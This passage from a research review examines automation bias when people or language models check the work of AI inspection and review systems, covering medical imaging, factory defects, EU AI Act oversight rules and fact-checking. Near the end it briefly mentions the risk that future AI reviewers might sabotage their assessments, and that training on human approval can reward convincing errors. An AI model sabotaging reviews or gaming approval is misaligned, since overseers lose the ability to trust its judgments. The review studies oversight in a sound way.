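Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the period with AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, so the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a factory where inspectors use AI every day and have to work without it when it breaks down.

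The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice by the third phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

AI may also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later got better results when working independently, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

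Even when people find more with AI, the additional findings may be minor. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports on 17,604 colonoscopies, in which doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients when using AI and 27.3% when not. The increase came mainly from very small adenomas, and detection of advanced ones did not differ significantly. A factory that tests its inspectors for loss of skill should therefore record which defects they find as well as how many. To learn whether AI caused any loss of skill, it would have to assign inspectors at random to work with or without AI for some months, then have them all inspect the same parts without it.

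## Experiments that change how or when the cue is shown

In most of the experiments on cues, the cue appeared together with the image, and nothing on the screen showed how much to trust it. A factory can change this without a better AI by delaying the cue, warning people about it, rewording it, showing how certain the AI is, adding an explanation, or moving the threshold at which the AI raises an alert. Researchers have tested most of these changes, and nearly all of them have drawbacks.

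### Searching first, then seeing the box

If a box makes people search less, one remedy is to hide it until they have searched. US regulators required this order for mammogram software, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022). Kunar tested it by having 20 untrained people from a university participant pool judge 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions. One mammogram in ten contained a cancer. As in the earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues, a red box correctly marked 60% of the cancers, and the rest had a misplaced box or none. The box appeared with the image in one session. In the other, participants answered before seeing the box and could then change their answer.

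Participants missed 21% of the cancers when the box appeared after a delay and 29% when it appeared immediately, with no significant difference in commission errors. The delay helped when the box was in the wrong place. But when the box was on the cancer, participants missed 11% with the delay and 6% without it. For cancers with no box, the delay made no significant difference.

Kunar suggests that participants stuck to their first answer and dismissed a correct box that contradicted it. The benefit with misplaced boxes is harder to explain. The second look took only about half a second, so participants did not search again. Kunar thinks they trusted the AI to have found something they had missed, and so answered "present" because of a box in the wrong place. This would have counted as correct, since they did not have to point to the cancer. But that habit should also have caused more commission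 errors on cancer-free images, and it did not. It seems more likely that participants had already found these cancers in their first search and did not change their answer when a box appeared somewhere else.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how good the AI is. Suppose the AI marks a share *p* of the cancers correctly. The delay adds 5 percentage points to the miss rate for those cancers and subtracts some amount *g* from the rate for the others, so it breaks even when

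5*p* = *g*(1 − *p*).

If Kunar's overall miss rates are averages over all cancers, *g* is 27.5 points and the break-even share is about 85%. If they are simple averages of the three kinds of cue, *g* is 14.5 points and the break-even share is about 74%. The AI at Siemens flagged 93% of the defective circuit boards, which is above both break-even shares. Delaying the heatmap would therefore have made workers there miss more defects, if they behaved like Kunar's participants and the heatmap usually coloured the right component.

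People who know that a box is coming may also search carelessly before it appears. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people covered less of the image in this first search than they did without software. Kunar considers the worry answered, because participants missed fewer cancers with a delayed box than with an immediate one. But the experiment did not compare either with unaided work, so both findings can be true.

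When the AI rating was wrong, the six breast radiologists in Pesapane's study did hardly any better if they made their own decision before seeing it. The AI rated the whole mammogram, so no mark drew their attention away from the rest of the image. Delaying an AI cue may therefore protect people's visual search more than their judgment.

In a separate experiment, Kunar tested showing the box only on request. The 20 participants gave a first answer and could then ask to see the AI's result. They asked on 34% of the images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the box appeared at once, but they wrongly reported a cancer on 17% of cancer-free images, compared with 30%. Their d' was no better or worse. Kunar discarded 14% of the responses in this experiment for being too fast or too slow. Many of those came within a fifth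 of a second, so some participants were hardly trying.

Two earlier studies that Kunar cited had favoured cues on request. In one, Hupse and colleagues found that mammogram readers detected masses better when they could call up the marks on request. But cancers were common in that study, and readers saw some of the mammograms more than once. In the other, participants earned points for good results, which may have encouraged them to request cues more often. Cues on request also have a weakness in that an inspector who has overlooked a crack has no particular reason to ask for one.

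### Warning people about the AI's errors

Warning people that a cue can be wrong costs almost nothing. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson told 20 people that the boxes marking possible cancers greatly helped in finding them, and told another 20 that a wrong box was likely to make them miss a cancer. The two groups made about the same errors.

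The researchers then tried much stronger messages on new participants. One group read that the boxes had been accurate and should be used, while the other read that the boxes were often wrong and must be ignored. When half of the mammograms contained a cancer, the warned group missed fewer cancers outside misplaced boxes and made fewer commission errors on images with a false box. When only 10% contained a cancer, the warning reduced commission errors but not misses. The warning did not significantly affect how many cancers people missed when the AI had marked nothing, at either cancer rate.

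Although the warned group was told to ignore every box, it still benefited from correct boxes and still missed more cancers without them. Kunar and Watson take this as a sign that people cannot help looking at such a conspicuous mark. Their comparison probably overstates the warning's effect, because every participant read either the warning or a message telling them to use the boxes, and the second message may account for some of the difference. A factory could hardly adopt the warning as it stands, because there is no point in paying for an AI and telling inspectors to ignore it.

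*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested messages closer to those a company might display. Participants judged whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells, which supposedly showed whether a patient had a fictitious disease. A label above each sample gave the AI's verdict. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, all with the same nearly even mix of dark and light cells. The task required no visual search, and people working alone rarely got these samples wrong, so most errors on them came from following the AI.

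| Participants and message | Errors where the AI was wrong, with message | Same, without message |
|---|---|---|
| 175 students: "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| The same experiment: "80% correct" | 20% | 29% |
| 198 online participants: general warning | 17% | 30% |
| 243 online participants: general warning | 32% | 35% |

Students who read "20% wrong" did better than those who read nothing, at least in the second half of the AI-assisted trials, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant. These results only weakly support Vicente and Matute's conclusion that companies should state the error rate rather than the accuracy.

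The last two rows are more worrying. The same general warning, that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, nearly halved the errors in one experiment and made no significant difference in the other. In the latter experiment, people without AI got only 4% of the same samples wrong. More than four in five of those with AI said they had noticed errors in its advice, and they put its error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true 17%. So they followed wrong advice on a task people could do easily without AI, even though they knew roughly how often the advice was wrong.

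The warning may also have helped after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had used the AI without the warning still misjudged 24% of the samples it used to get wrong. Those who had seen the warning misjudged 15%, which was not significantly more than the 6% for people who had never had the AI. An inspector whose AI regularly passes a certain kind of scratch might likewise learn to pass it, and keep doing so when the system is down.

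### The wording of the message

Patterson and Kunar replaced the box with a text message next to the mammogram. They ran four experiments with 152 people from a university research panel. Each person saw 300 images, 30 of which showed a cancer. The AI flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 cancer-free images, so more than four in five of its alerts were false. The alert read "Cancer Present" in two experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. For each wording, one group saw a message only on suspected images, and the other also saw a message, such as "Cancer Absent", on the remaining images.

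People missed the fewest cancers when the definite wording appeared only on suspected images. Commission errors did not differ significantly between the four versions. Patterson and Kunar had expected an explicit all-clear to discourage searching, and the gap in miss rates between flagged and unflagged cancers was indeed wider when every image carried a message. It was also wider with the definite wording. The gap can widen because people miss more of the unflagged cancers or because they miss fewer of the flagged ones, so a wide gap is not necessarily bad.

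One group's results cast doubt on the comparison of wordings. People who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspected images missed more of the cancers that the AI had flagged than of those it had not. Patterson and Kunar can't explain this. If that group was unusual, the advantage of "Cancer Present" may also be due to chance. Nobody worked without AI in these experiments, so they can't show whether any of the four messages was better than none.

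The result on all-clears seems more useful to a factory, because many inspection screens show "OK" on every item that passes. Leaving the screen blank for those items might encourage inspectors to search more carefully. The factory would then need another sign that the system is running, since a blank screen could also mean the camera has failed.

### Colouring the boxes by how doubtful they are

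Patterson and Kunar's messages did not change with the AI's certainty. An AI can also be uncertain about whether there is a fault or about where it is, so a confidence score for the first does not show how likely the highlight is to be misplaced.

In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 crowd workers to correct boxes that an AI had drawn around cars, cyclists and other objects in street photographs. Each worker corrected 15 images. For half of the workers, the edges of each box ranged from blue, where the AI's uncertainty about the position was low, to red, where it was high.

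The researchers measured quality by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Identical boxes score 100%. A box of the right size shifted sideways by a tenth of its width scores 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 82%.

The AI's own boxes scored 86.9%. Workers shown plain boxes raised this to 88.28%, and those shown coloured boxes raised it to 88.98%. The 0.70-point difference is small, but workers with plain boxes had added only about 1.4 points to the AI's score. The colours also cut the time per image by 7.2%, from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds.

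Neither gain is firmly established. The saving in time is significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the colours could not slow people down. The gain in quality falls to 0.40 points and is no longer significant after adjustment for the initial quality of the boxes, though it remains significant on the two thirds of images where the AI was least certain.

The evidence that people shifted their effort is stronger. Workers with plain boxes changed the doubtful ones less often than the certain ones. With colours, they changed the doubtful ones more often and left more of the blue ones alone. This saves time if the blue boxes are accurate, but it makes people less likely to correct any that are wrong. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest occasionally asking workers to check some blue boxes and monitoring how often they correct them.

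The same idea could help with misplaced highlights in a factory, but probably not with faults the AI misses, because they have no box to colour. The researchers scored only objects that the AI had boxed, so their results don't show whether people who concentrated on red boxes overlooked objects without boxes. The method also needs an AI trained to estimate the error in its own boxes. A classifier with a separate explanation method, as in the chocolate experiments, doesn't produce that estimate.

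### Explanations and what they highlight

*How explainable AI affects human performance*, Müller's review of 68 studies, includes 47 that compared heatmaps or similar displays with no explanation. Of these, 55% found a benefit, 30% found a harm, and 70% found no effect in at least one comparison. The figures total more than 100% because a single study could report all three. They don't measure how likely a heatmap is to help, because a benefit in one condition counted as much as a benefit overall, and barely half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

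Several of the studies found that heatmaps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. In one, people agreed more with the AI's uncertain predictions and less with its confident ones. In another, heatmaps led medical experts to report disease in healthy images. Radiologists in the Siemens researchers' study often made the same error when they accepted the AI's false alarms.

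People who saw heatmaps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart, such as closely related species, consistently did better in a later test. A factory might therefore benefit more from using heatmaps to train new inspectors than from using them on the line. An instructor can choose examples where the highlighted area contains the defect, which an inspector on the line can't do.

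A heatmap can look sensible without showing what influenced the AI. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tests whether heatmaps show what influenced classifiers that sort semiconductor wafers by their pattern of defects. In a deletion test, a program erases pixels in the heatmap's order of importance, from most to least, while recording the classifier's confidence in its original answer. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence drops sharply early on. The score is the average confidence over the whole process, so lower is better.

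The two most accurate classifiers scored about 0.5. Their heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which more than half of the studies in Müller's review used. Each classifier's heatmaps had a patch of colour in much the same place on almost every wafer, wherever the defects were, and that place differed between the two classifiers. The correlation between the heatmaps and the defects was practically zero. A less accurate classifier with another kind of heatmap scored 0.21, and its heatmaps followed the defects somewhat better.

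However, the ranking depended on how the program erased pixels. The map that scored best when the program blanked them ranked near the bottom when it blurred them. A single faithfulness score from a supplier is therefore very little evidence that a map is faithful.

An inspector is better served by a map that covers the defect than by one that faithfully shows what the classifier relied on. An engineer looking for flaws in the AI does need a faithful map, even if it shows that the classifier relies on the background. On photographs of ordinary products, the maps that overlapped best with the real defects had the worst deletion score, so they were a better guide to the defects than to the classifier. The best overlap was only 24%, by the same measure as for the street photographs, though a large patch around a thin scratch scores badly even when it covers the whole scratch. The audit had no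 human participants, so it is unknown how far such maps would mislead an inspector.

### Moving the AI's threshold

False alarms increase quickly as the threshold falls. In the earlier batch of 10,000 parts with 100 faults, the AI detected 90 of the faults and had a d' of about 2.9. With the same d' and other thresholds, it would perform as follows.

| Faults the AI detects | Faults it misses | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
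|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 184 | 30% |
| 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 95 | 5 | 990 | 9% |
| 99 | 1 | 2,715 | 4% |

Increasing the number of detected faults from 80 to 90 adds 31 false alarms for each additional fault detected. Detecting the next five faults adds 99 false alarms per fault, and detecting the four after that adds about 430 per fault.

What matters to the factory is how many faults get past the AI and the inspector together. If the AI detects a share *h* of the faults, and the inspector rejects a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the ones the AI misses, their joint hit rate is

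*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*.

In the harder chocolate experiment, participants with boxes rejected 98% of the trays on which the box marked the fault and 49% of those on which the AI had missed it. At these rates, lowering the threshold so that the AI detects 95 of the 100 faults instead of 90 would raise the joint hit rate from 93.1% to 95.6%. The factory would stop only two or three more faulty parts, because the inspector would have caught about half of the five additional faults anyway. If the extra 495 false alarms made the inspector a little careless and they rejected only 95.4% of the correctly marked faults, the gain would disappear.

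A low threshold helps more where nobody inspects the parts the AI passes, as in the electronics factories. *b* is zero there, and the same change would stop almost five more faulty parts.

Two of Vicente and Matute's experiments compared how readily people accept an AI's false alarms and its misses. Some participants had an AI that wrongly reported the disease, and others had one that wrongly ruled it out. The researchers expected people to accept false alarms more readily, as the less dangerous error, but found no significant difference. This result may not apply to an inspection line, because the participants had nothing to search for and lost nothing by either mistake. In a search task, a false alarm gives the person a place to check, but a miss does not.

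### Which remedies professionals have tried

Researchers seem to have tested only one of these remedies, heatmaps, on a factory's own inspectors, in the experiment at Siemens. Radiologists have tried heatmaps too, with mixed results, but domain experts took part in only six of the 68 studies in Müller's review. Hupse and colleagues studied timing with mammogram readers whose cases included an unrealistic number of cancers, and Pesapane studied it with six radiologists.

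The evidence on the other remedies comes from people who are not professional inspectors. Kunar's experiments on timing and the work on message wording used university participants, the tests of warnings used university and online participants, and the test of coloured boxes used crowd workers. The threshold calculation has not been tested directly on inspectors, and Wickens and Colcombe's experiments with student pilots are about the closest to such a test. Kunar and Watson suspect that warnings would help trainee radiologists more than experienced ones, who already depend less on the marks, but they have not tested either group.

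## What the findings mean for human oversight of AI

Companies and lawmakers often rely on human oversight, in which a person is expected to catch an AI system's errors. In the inspection studies, people were checking an AI whose cues also indicated where to look or suggested that there was nothing to find. A person in that position is not a fully independent check, so how well they inspect alone is a poor guide to how many of the AI's errors they will catch.

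### How many faults get past both

Suppose an AI misses 10 of 100 faults and an inspector confirms the 90 that it finds. How many faults escape then depends on how many of the other 10 the inspector catches. Without AI assistance, the median mammogram reader in the study by Taib and colleagues found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, compared with 39% with assistance. If inspectors did the same, 2.9 of the 10 faults would escape without assistance and 6.1 would escape with it.

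| Who checks what | Faults that escape, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks the AI, or the inspector sees only flagged items | 10 |
| The inspector sees every item and catches 71% of the faults the AI missed | 2.9 |
| The inspector sees every item and catches 39% of them | 6.1 |
| The same, but the inspector also dismisses four of the 90 correct alerts | 10.1 |

The mammography figures serve only as an illustration, and the gap could be much smaller or larger in a factory.

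Multiplying the AI's miss rate by the readers' unaided miss rate predicts 2.9 escapes, about half the number that get through. The readers' own behaviour changed between the two rounds, probably because of the AI. The usual explanation, that people and machines find the same items difficult, can't account for the gap. Taib and colleagues measured the readers' unaided detection rate of 71% on the same cancers that the AI had missed, so it already reflects any shared difficulty.

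In the last row, the inspector cancels the benefit by wrongly dismissing just four correct alerts, letting slightly more faults through than the AI would alone. The Siemens workers who saw only a score passed about one in six of the defective boards that their AI had correctly flagged. At that rate, an inspector would wrongly dismiss 15 of 90 correct alerts.

The human check may still be worth having, because the inspector also catches false alarms. At the Siemens factory in Rastatt, operators who trusted every alert would scrap 39 sound boards for each defective one.

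### When a pair beats its better member

The same thing happens well beyond inspection. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

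The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, the pair did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%.

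Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Another explanation, from the alarm experiments, is that people tend to give good aids too little weight. This hurts their performance only a little if the aid is worse than they are, but a great deal if it is better. The untrained people who judged the Siemens circuit boards fit this pattern, because the heatmap helped them a great deal but they still performed well below the AI.

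An update suggests that newer AI has not changed this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers and barely overlaps with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself.

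In the new analysis, human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and dividing the work doesn't always help. For example, airport screeners found fewer knives when the explosives detection software put a frame around the wrong object.

Judged only by average accuracy, these results favour using whichever is more accurate, the inspector or the AI, alone. That is reasonable for a stable, well-tested AI, but most experiments hold the AI's quality constant, and oversight matters most when that quality changes. Suppose a failing lamp raised the AI's misses from 10 to 50 in every 100 faults. An inspector who still caught 39% of those misses would stop about 20 faults instead of four, and might notice that something was wrong.

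Inspectors might not notice when an alert system starts missing more defects. In a study by Alberdi and colleagues, some mammogram readers thought the software's marks had become more useful when it was in fact leaving far more cancers unmarked. Regular tests on parts with known defects are a safer way to detect such a change than inspectors' impressions.

### Whether expertise protects people

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, about a third of them in healthcare. It concludes that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias, though far from a complete one. In one experiment, doctors read electrocardiograms. When the computer suggested a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell from 85% to 42% among doctors training in cardiology, and from 86% to 27% among the others.

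Experience may help inspectors least when the AI misses a fault. Romeo and Conti report that in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, less experienced radiologists made more commission errors, but omission errors were similar at every level of experience. In another study, people found it harder to notice an AI's misses than its false alarms. A company that relies on senior inspectors to catch faults the AI misses may therefore gain little from their experience.

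The size of the problem is hard to judge from this review because the studies most often measured automation bias by how often people agreed with wrong advice. That count includes mistakes people would have made anyway. Three of the studies found no automation bias. In one of these, on renewing teachers' contracts, people mainly followed advice that matched their stereotypes.

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found similar disagreement among 37 studies of AI that helps people analyse data. Even with subject experts as participants and the AI in the same role, one study found automation bias and another did not. They blame vague descriptions of the task, experiments without a realistic context, and too little testing with the people who would use the system.

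The survey also reports that experts depend less on explanations of individual recommendations, because they can often decide from the raw data. Airport screeners who found bombs that the software had missed did much the same. Whether experts also resist wrong recommendations is a separate question, and the survey gives no clear answer to it.

How much people check seems to matter as much as who they are. Romeo and Conti describe a hiring experiment in which participants who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Telling participants that the AI could be wrong made them check more, while stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. If that holds for inspectors, putting their names on the inspection record will not by itself make them check more thoroughly.

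### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category with stricter duties. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the company that supplies the system, must enable the people overseeing it to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

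Awareness is a modest goal for human oversight, since people in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments knew roughly how often the AI was wrong and still often followed its wrong advice. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many of the AI's errors overseers catch, although a regulator could argue that oversight is not effective without such evidence.

The provider also controls only some of the causes of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as sources of the bias. In a factory, the company that uses the AI usually decides whether inspectors see unflagged items and how fast the belt runs, which affects how long they have to inspect each item. The provider can warn about automation bias in the manual but may have no say in these decisions.

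Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page, a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I. If the article covers inspection systems at all, the second date would apply to most of them.

Under Annex I, an AI system is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product requires assessment by an outside body. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still is. The introduction to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds that operating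 within a regulated product does not by itself give an AI a safety function.

Article 14 therefore almost certainly does not cover an AI that checks cooker hoods for scratches or chocolate for air bubbles. A system that checks food for broken glass would need a closer look.

An AI that checks the welds on pressure vessels is a harder case. A missed crack could kill someone, and European Commission guidance written before the amendment counts detecting worn safety-related parts as a safety function. But the law refers to components of a product, and the inspection camera stays in the factory when the vessel leaves. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, also written before the amendment, Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025) expected the high-risk duties to affect AI inspection of Class III medical devices, the highest-risk class.

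Mammography AI is a clearer case, because the software is itself a medical device and normally needs outside assessment. But the Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where medical-device law already gives equal protection. Airport bag-screening software falls under aviation law, which the Act lists separately in Section B of Annex I. Article 14 does not apply directly to products covered by the laws in that section, although the European Union expects those laws to adopt corresponding requirements in time.

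Most factory inspection will therefore probably remain outside the article. If a factory tests whether its inspectors catch defects the AI misses, it will do so for its own reasons, such as the cost of returned products.

### Checking AI-written text

People now also check what AI systems write. Developers use these checks to train and test the systems, so a checker who follows a wrong cue can affect more than one answer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people might always defer to an AI assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person.

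In *Human-AI Complementarity*, another Google DeepMind team (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking online workers to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. A separate AI searched the web and judged the same sentences. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for the majority vote of several workers.

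On the 280 sentences where the AI reported the lowest confidence, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' votes for those sentences and the AI's judgments for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave new groups of workers different parts of the AI's output. Workers who saw its reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided workers on the low-confidence sentences that the AI had judged correctly, but significantly worse on those it had judged wrongly. They followed the AI despite several warnings that the information could mislead them. Workers who saw only the search results and selected quotations did better than unaided workers when the AI was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%). A majority vote of workers with this help brought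 overall accuracy to 91.3%.

Marking a suspicious place without giving a verdict may still lead inspectors to miss defects elsewhere. The circles in Moher and colleagues' letter search came without a verdict, and people still missed more letters outside them. In the fact-checking task, the evidence concerned the whole sentence the worker had to judge, so there was much less else to overlook.

Sending people only the doubtful cases has the same weakness as showing inspectors only flagged parts. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it misjudged about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no worker reviewed. Better help for the workers could not have corrected these errors, which made up about three quarters of those that remained in the best arrangement.

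In a later round with the same pool of workers, the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made workers significantly less accurate. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, perhaps because of practice, though better workers may also have been more likely to return. Either way, an aid that helps during a trial with new staff may need testing again once they know the job.

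### Replacing the human reviewer

If people defer too readily to a tool, a company might replace them with another AI. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether language models also defer too readily to tools when they check code for security flaws. The test used pairs of functions, which are small units of a program. One function in each pair contained a real flaw, and the other was the repaired version.

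The models received each function with notes in the style of a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances, claiming that a flawed function had a safety check that it lacked, or false alarms, claiming that a repaired function lacked a check that it had. The models could have identified either kind of false note by reading the code.

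The model deepseek-chat identified 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms had the opposite of their intended effect. The model correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions when given false alarms, compared with 67% when the notes were true, apparently because the alarm made it look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

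Two of the first four model configurations showed no loss from false assurances, but they called most functions flawed regardless of the notes. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved a model's verdicts towards the note's claim, and tested seven more models. False assurances moved the verdicts an average of 16 percentage points further than false alarms did (95% confidence interval 10 to 24).

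Mammogram readers similarly missed more cancers when the AI marked nothing. Unlike an alarm, which points to something to check, an assurance gives the reviewer a reason not to check. The comparison isn't exact, because the assurances were explicit claims about particular lines of code, whereas an inspection system often gives no alert.

The closest thing to a misplaced highlight was a set of true notes about concerns in other parts of the function. These notes hardly changed accuracy for the two models that Liu and Gao tested, which may mean that language models are less likely than people to stop at the first suspicious place. But the accuracy figure combines flawed and repaired functions, so a loss on one kind could have offset a gain on the other.

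Telling the model to be suspicious of the notes did not reliably help. Liu and Gao got better results by having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on flawed functions with false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant.

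Replacing the human reviewer with a model therefore doesn't remove the problem, at least for the models in this study. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and nine of the eleven configurations ran without extended reasoning, so stronger models might do better. Models do have one practical advantage. A person who has seen a mark can't look at the image again as if they hadn't, but a company can have a model review the same code with and without the tool's notes as often as it likes.

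Two AI systems may fail on the same cases. Jain and colleagues could improve on their AI only because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were difficult for it. They also warn that future AI reviewers might sabotage their assessments, which is a reason to keep some human checks even if the AI is more accurate on average.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Text has no fixed standard for what counts as a defect. On the chocolate trays, any deviation from a plain bar was a fault, and the Siemens workers had a reference image. But Jain and colleagues' workers chose among labels such as "inaccurate", "unsupported" and "disputed", which the researchers then had to merge into right and wrong. The researchers also tested single sentences rather than whole responses because it was easier to get reliable answers for them. Code is closer to a manufactured part because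 a company can test it against its specification, but the tests cover only the cases someone thought of.

Some of the errors also have no single location. An answer about a medicine may contain only true sentences but omit a dangerous side effect, which leaves no text for a box to mark. Two functions may each be correct but fail when a program uses them together. Liu and Gao's analyser examined one function at a time, so their experiment did not include such flaws.

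Drury's division of inspection into search and decision is less useful for checking text than for inspecting products. An inspector who looks directly at a scratch has most of the evidence they need. Someone who reads a false sentence may have to look elsewhere to learn that it is false, however long they study it. Eye tracking would therefore show much less about whether they had checked it properly.

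Finally, when developers train an AI system on people's judgments of its text, an omission error may make later faults harder to find, whereas in a factory it lets one faulty product through without making the next scratch harder to see. If the people judging the text approve convincing errors, the training can reward errors that look right.
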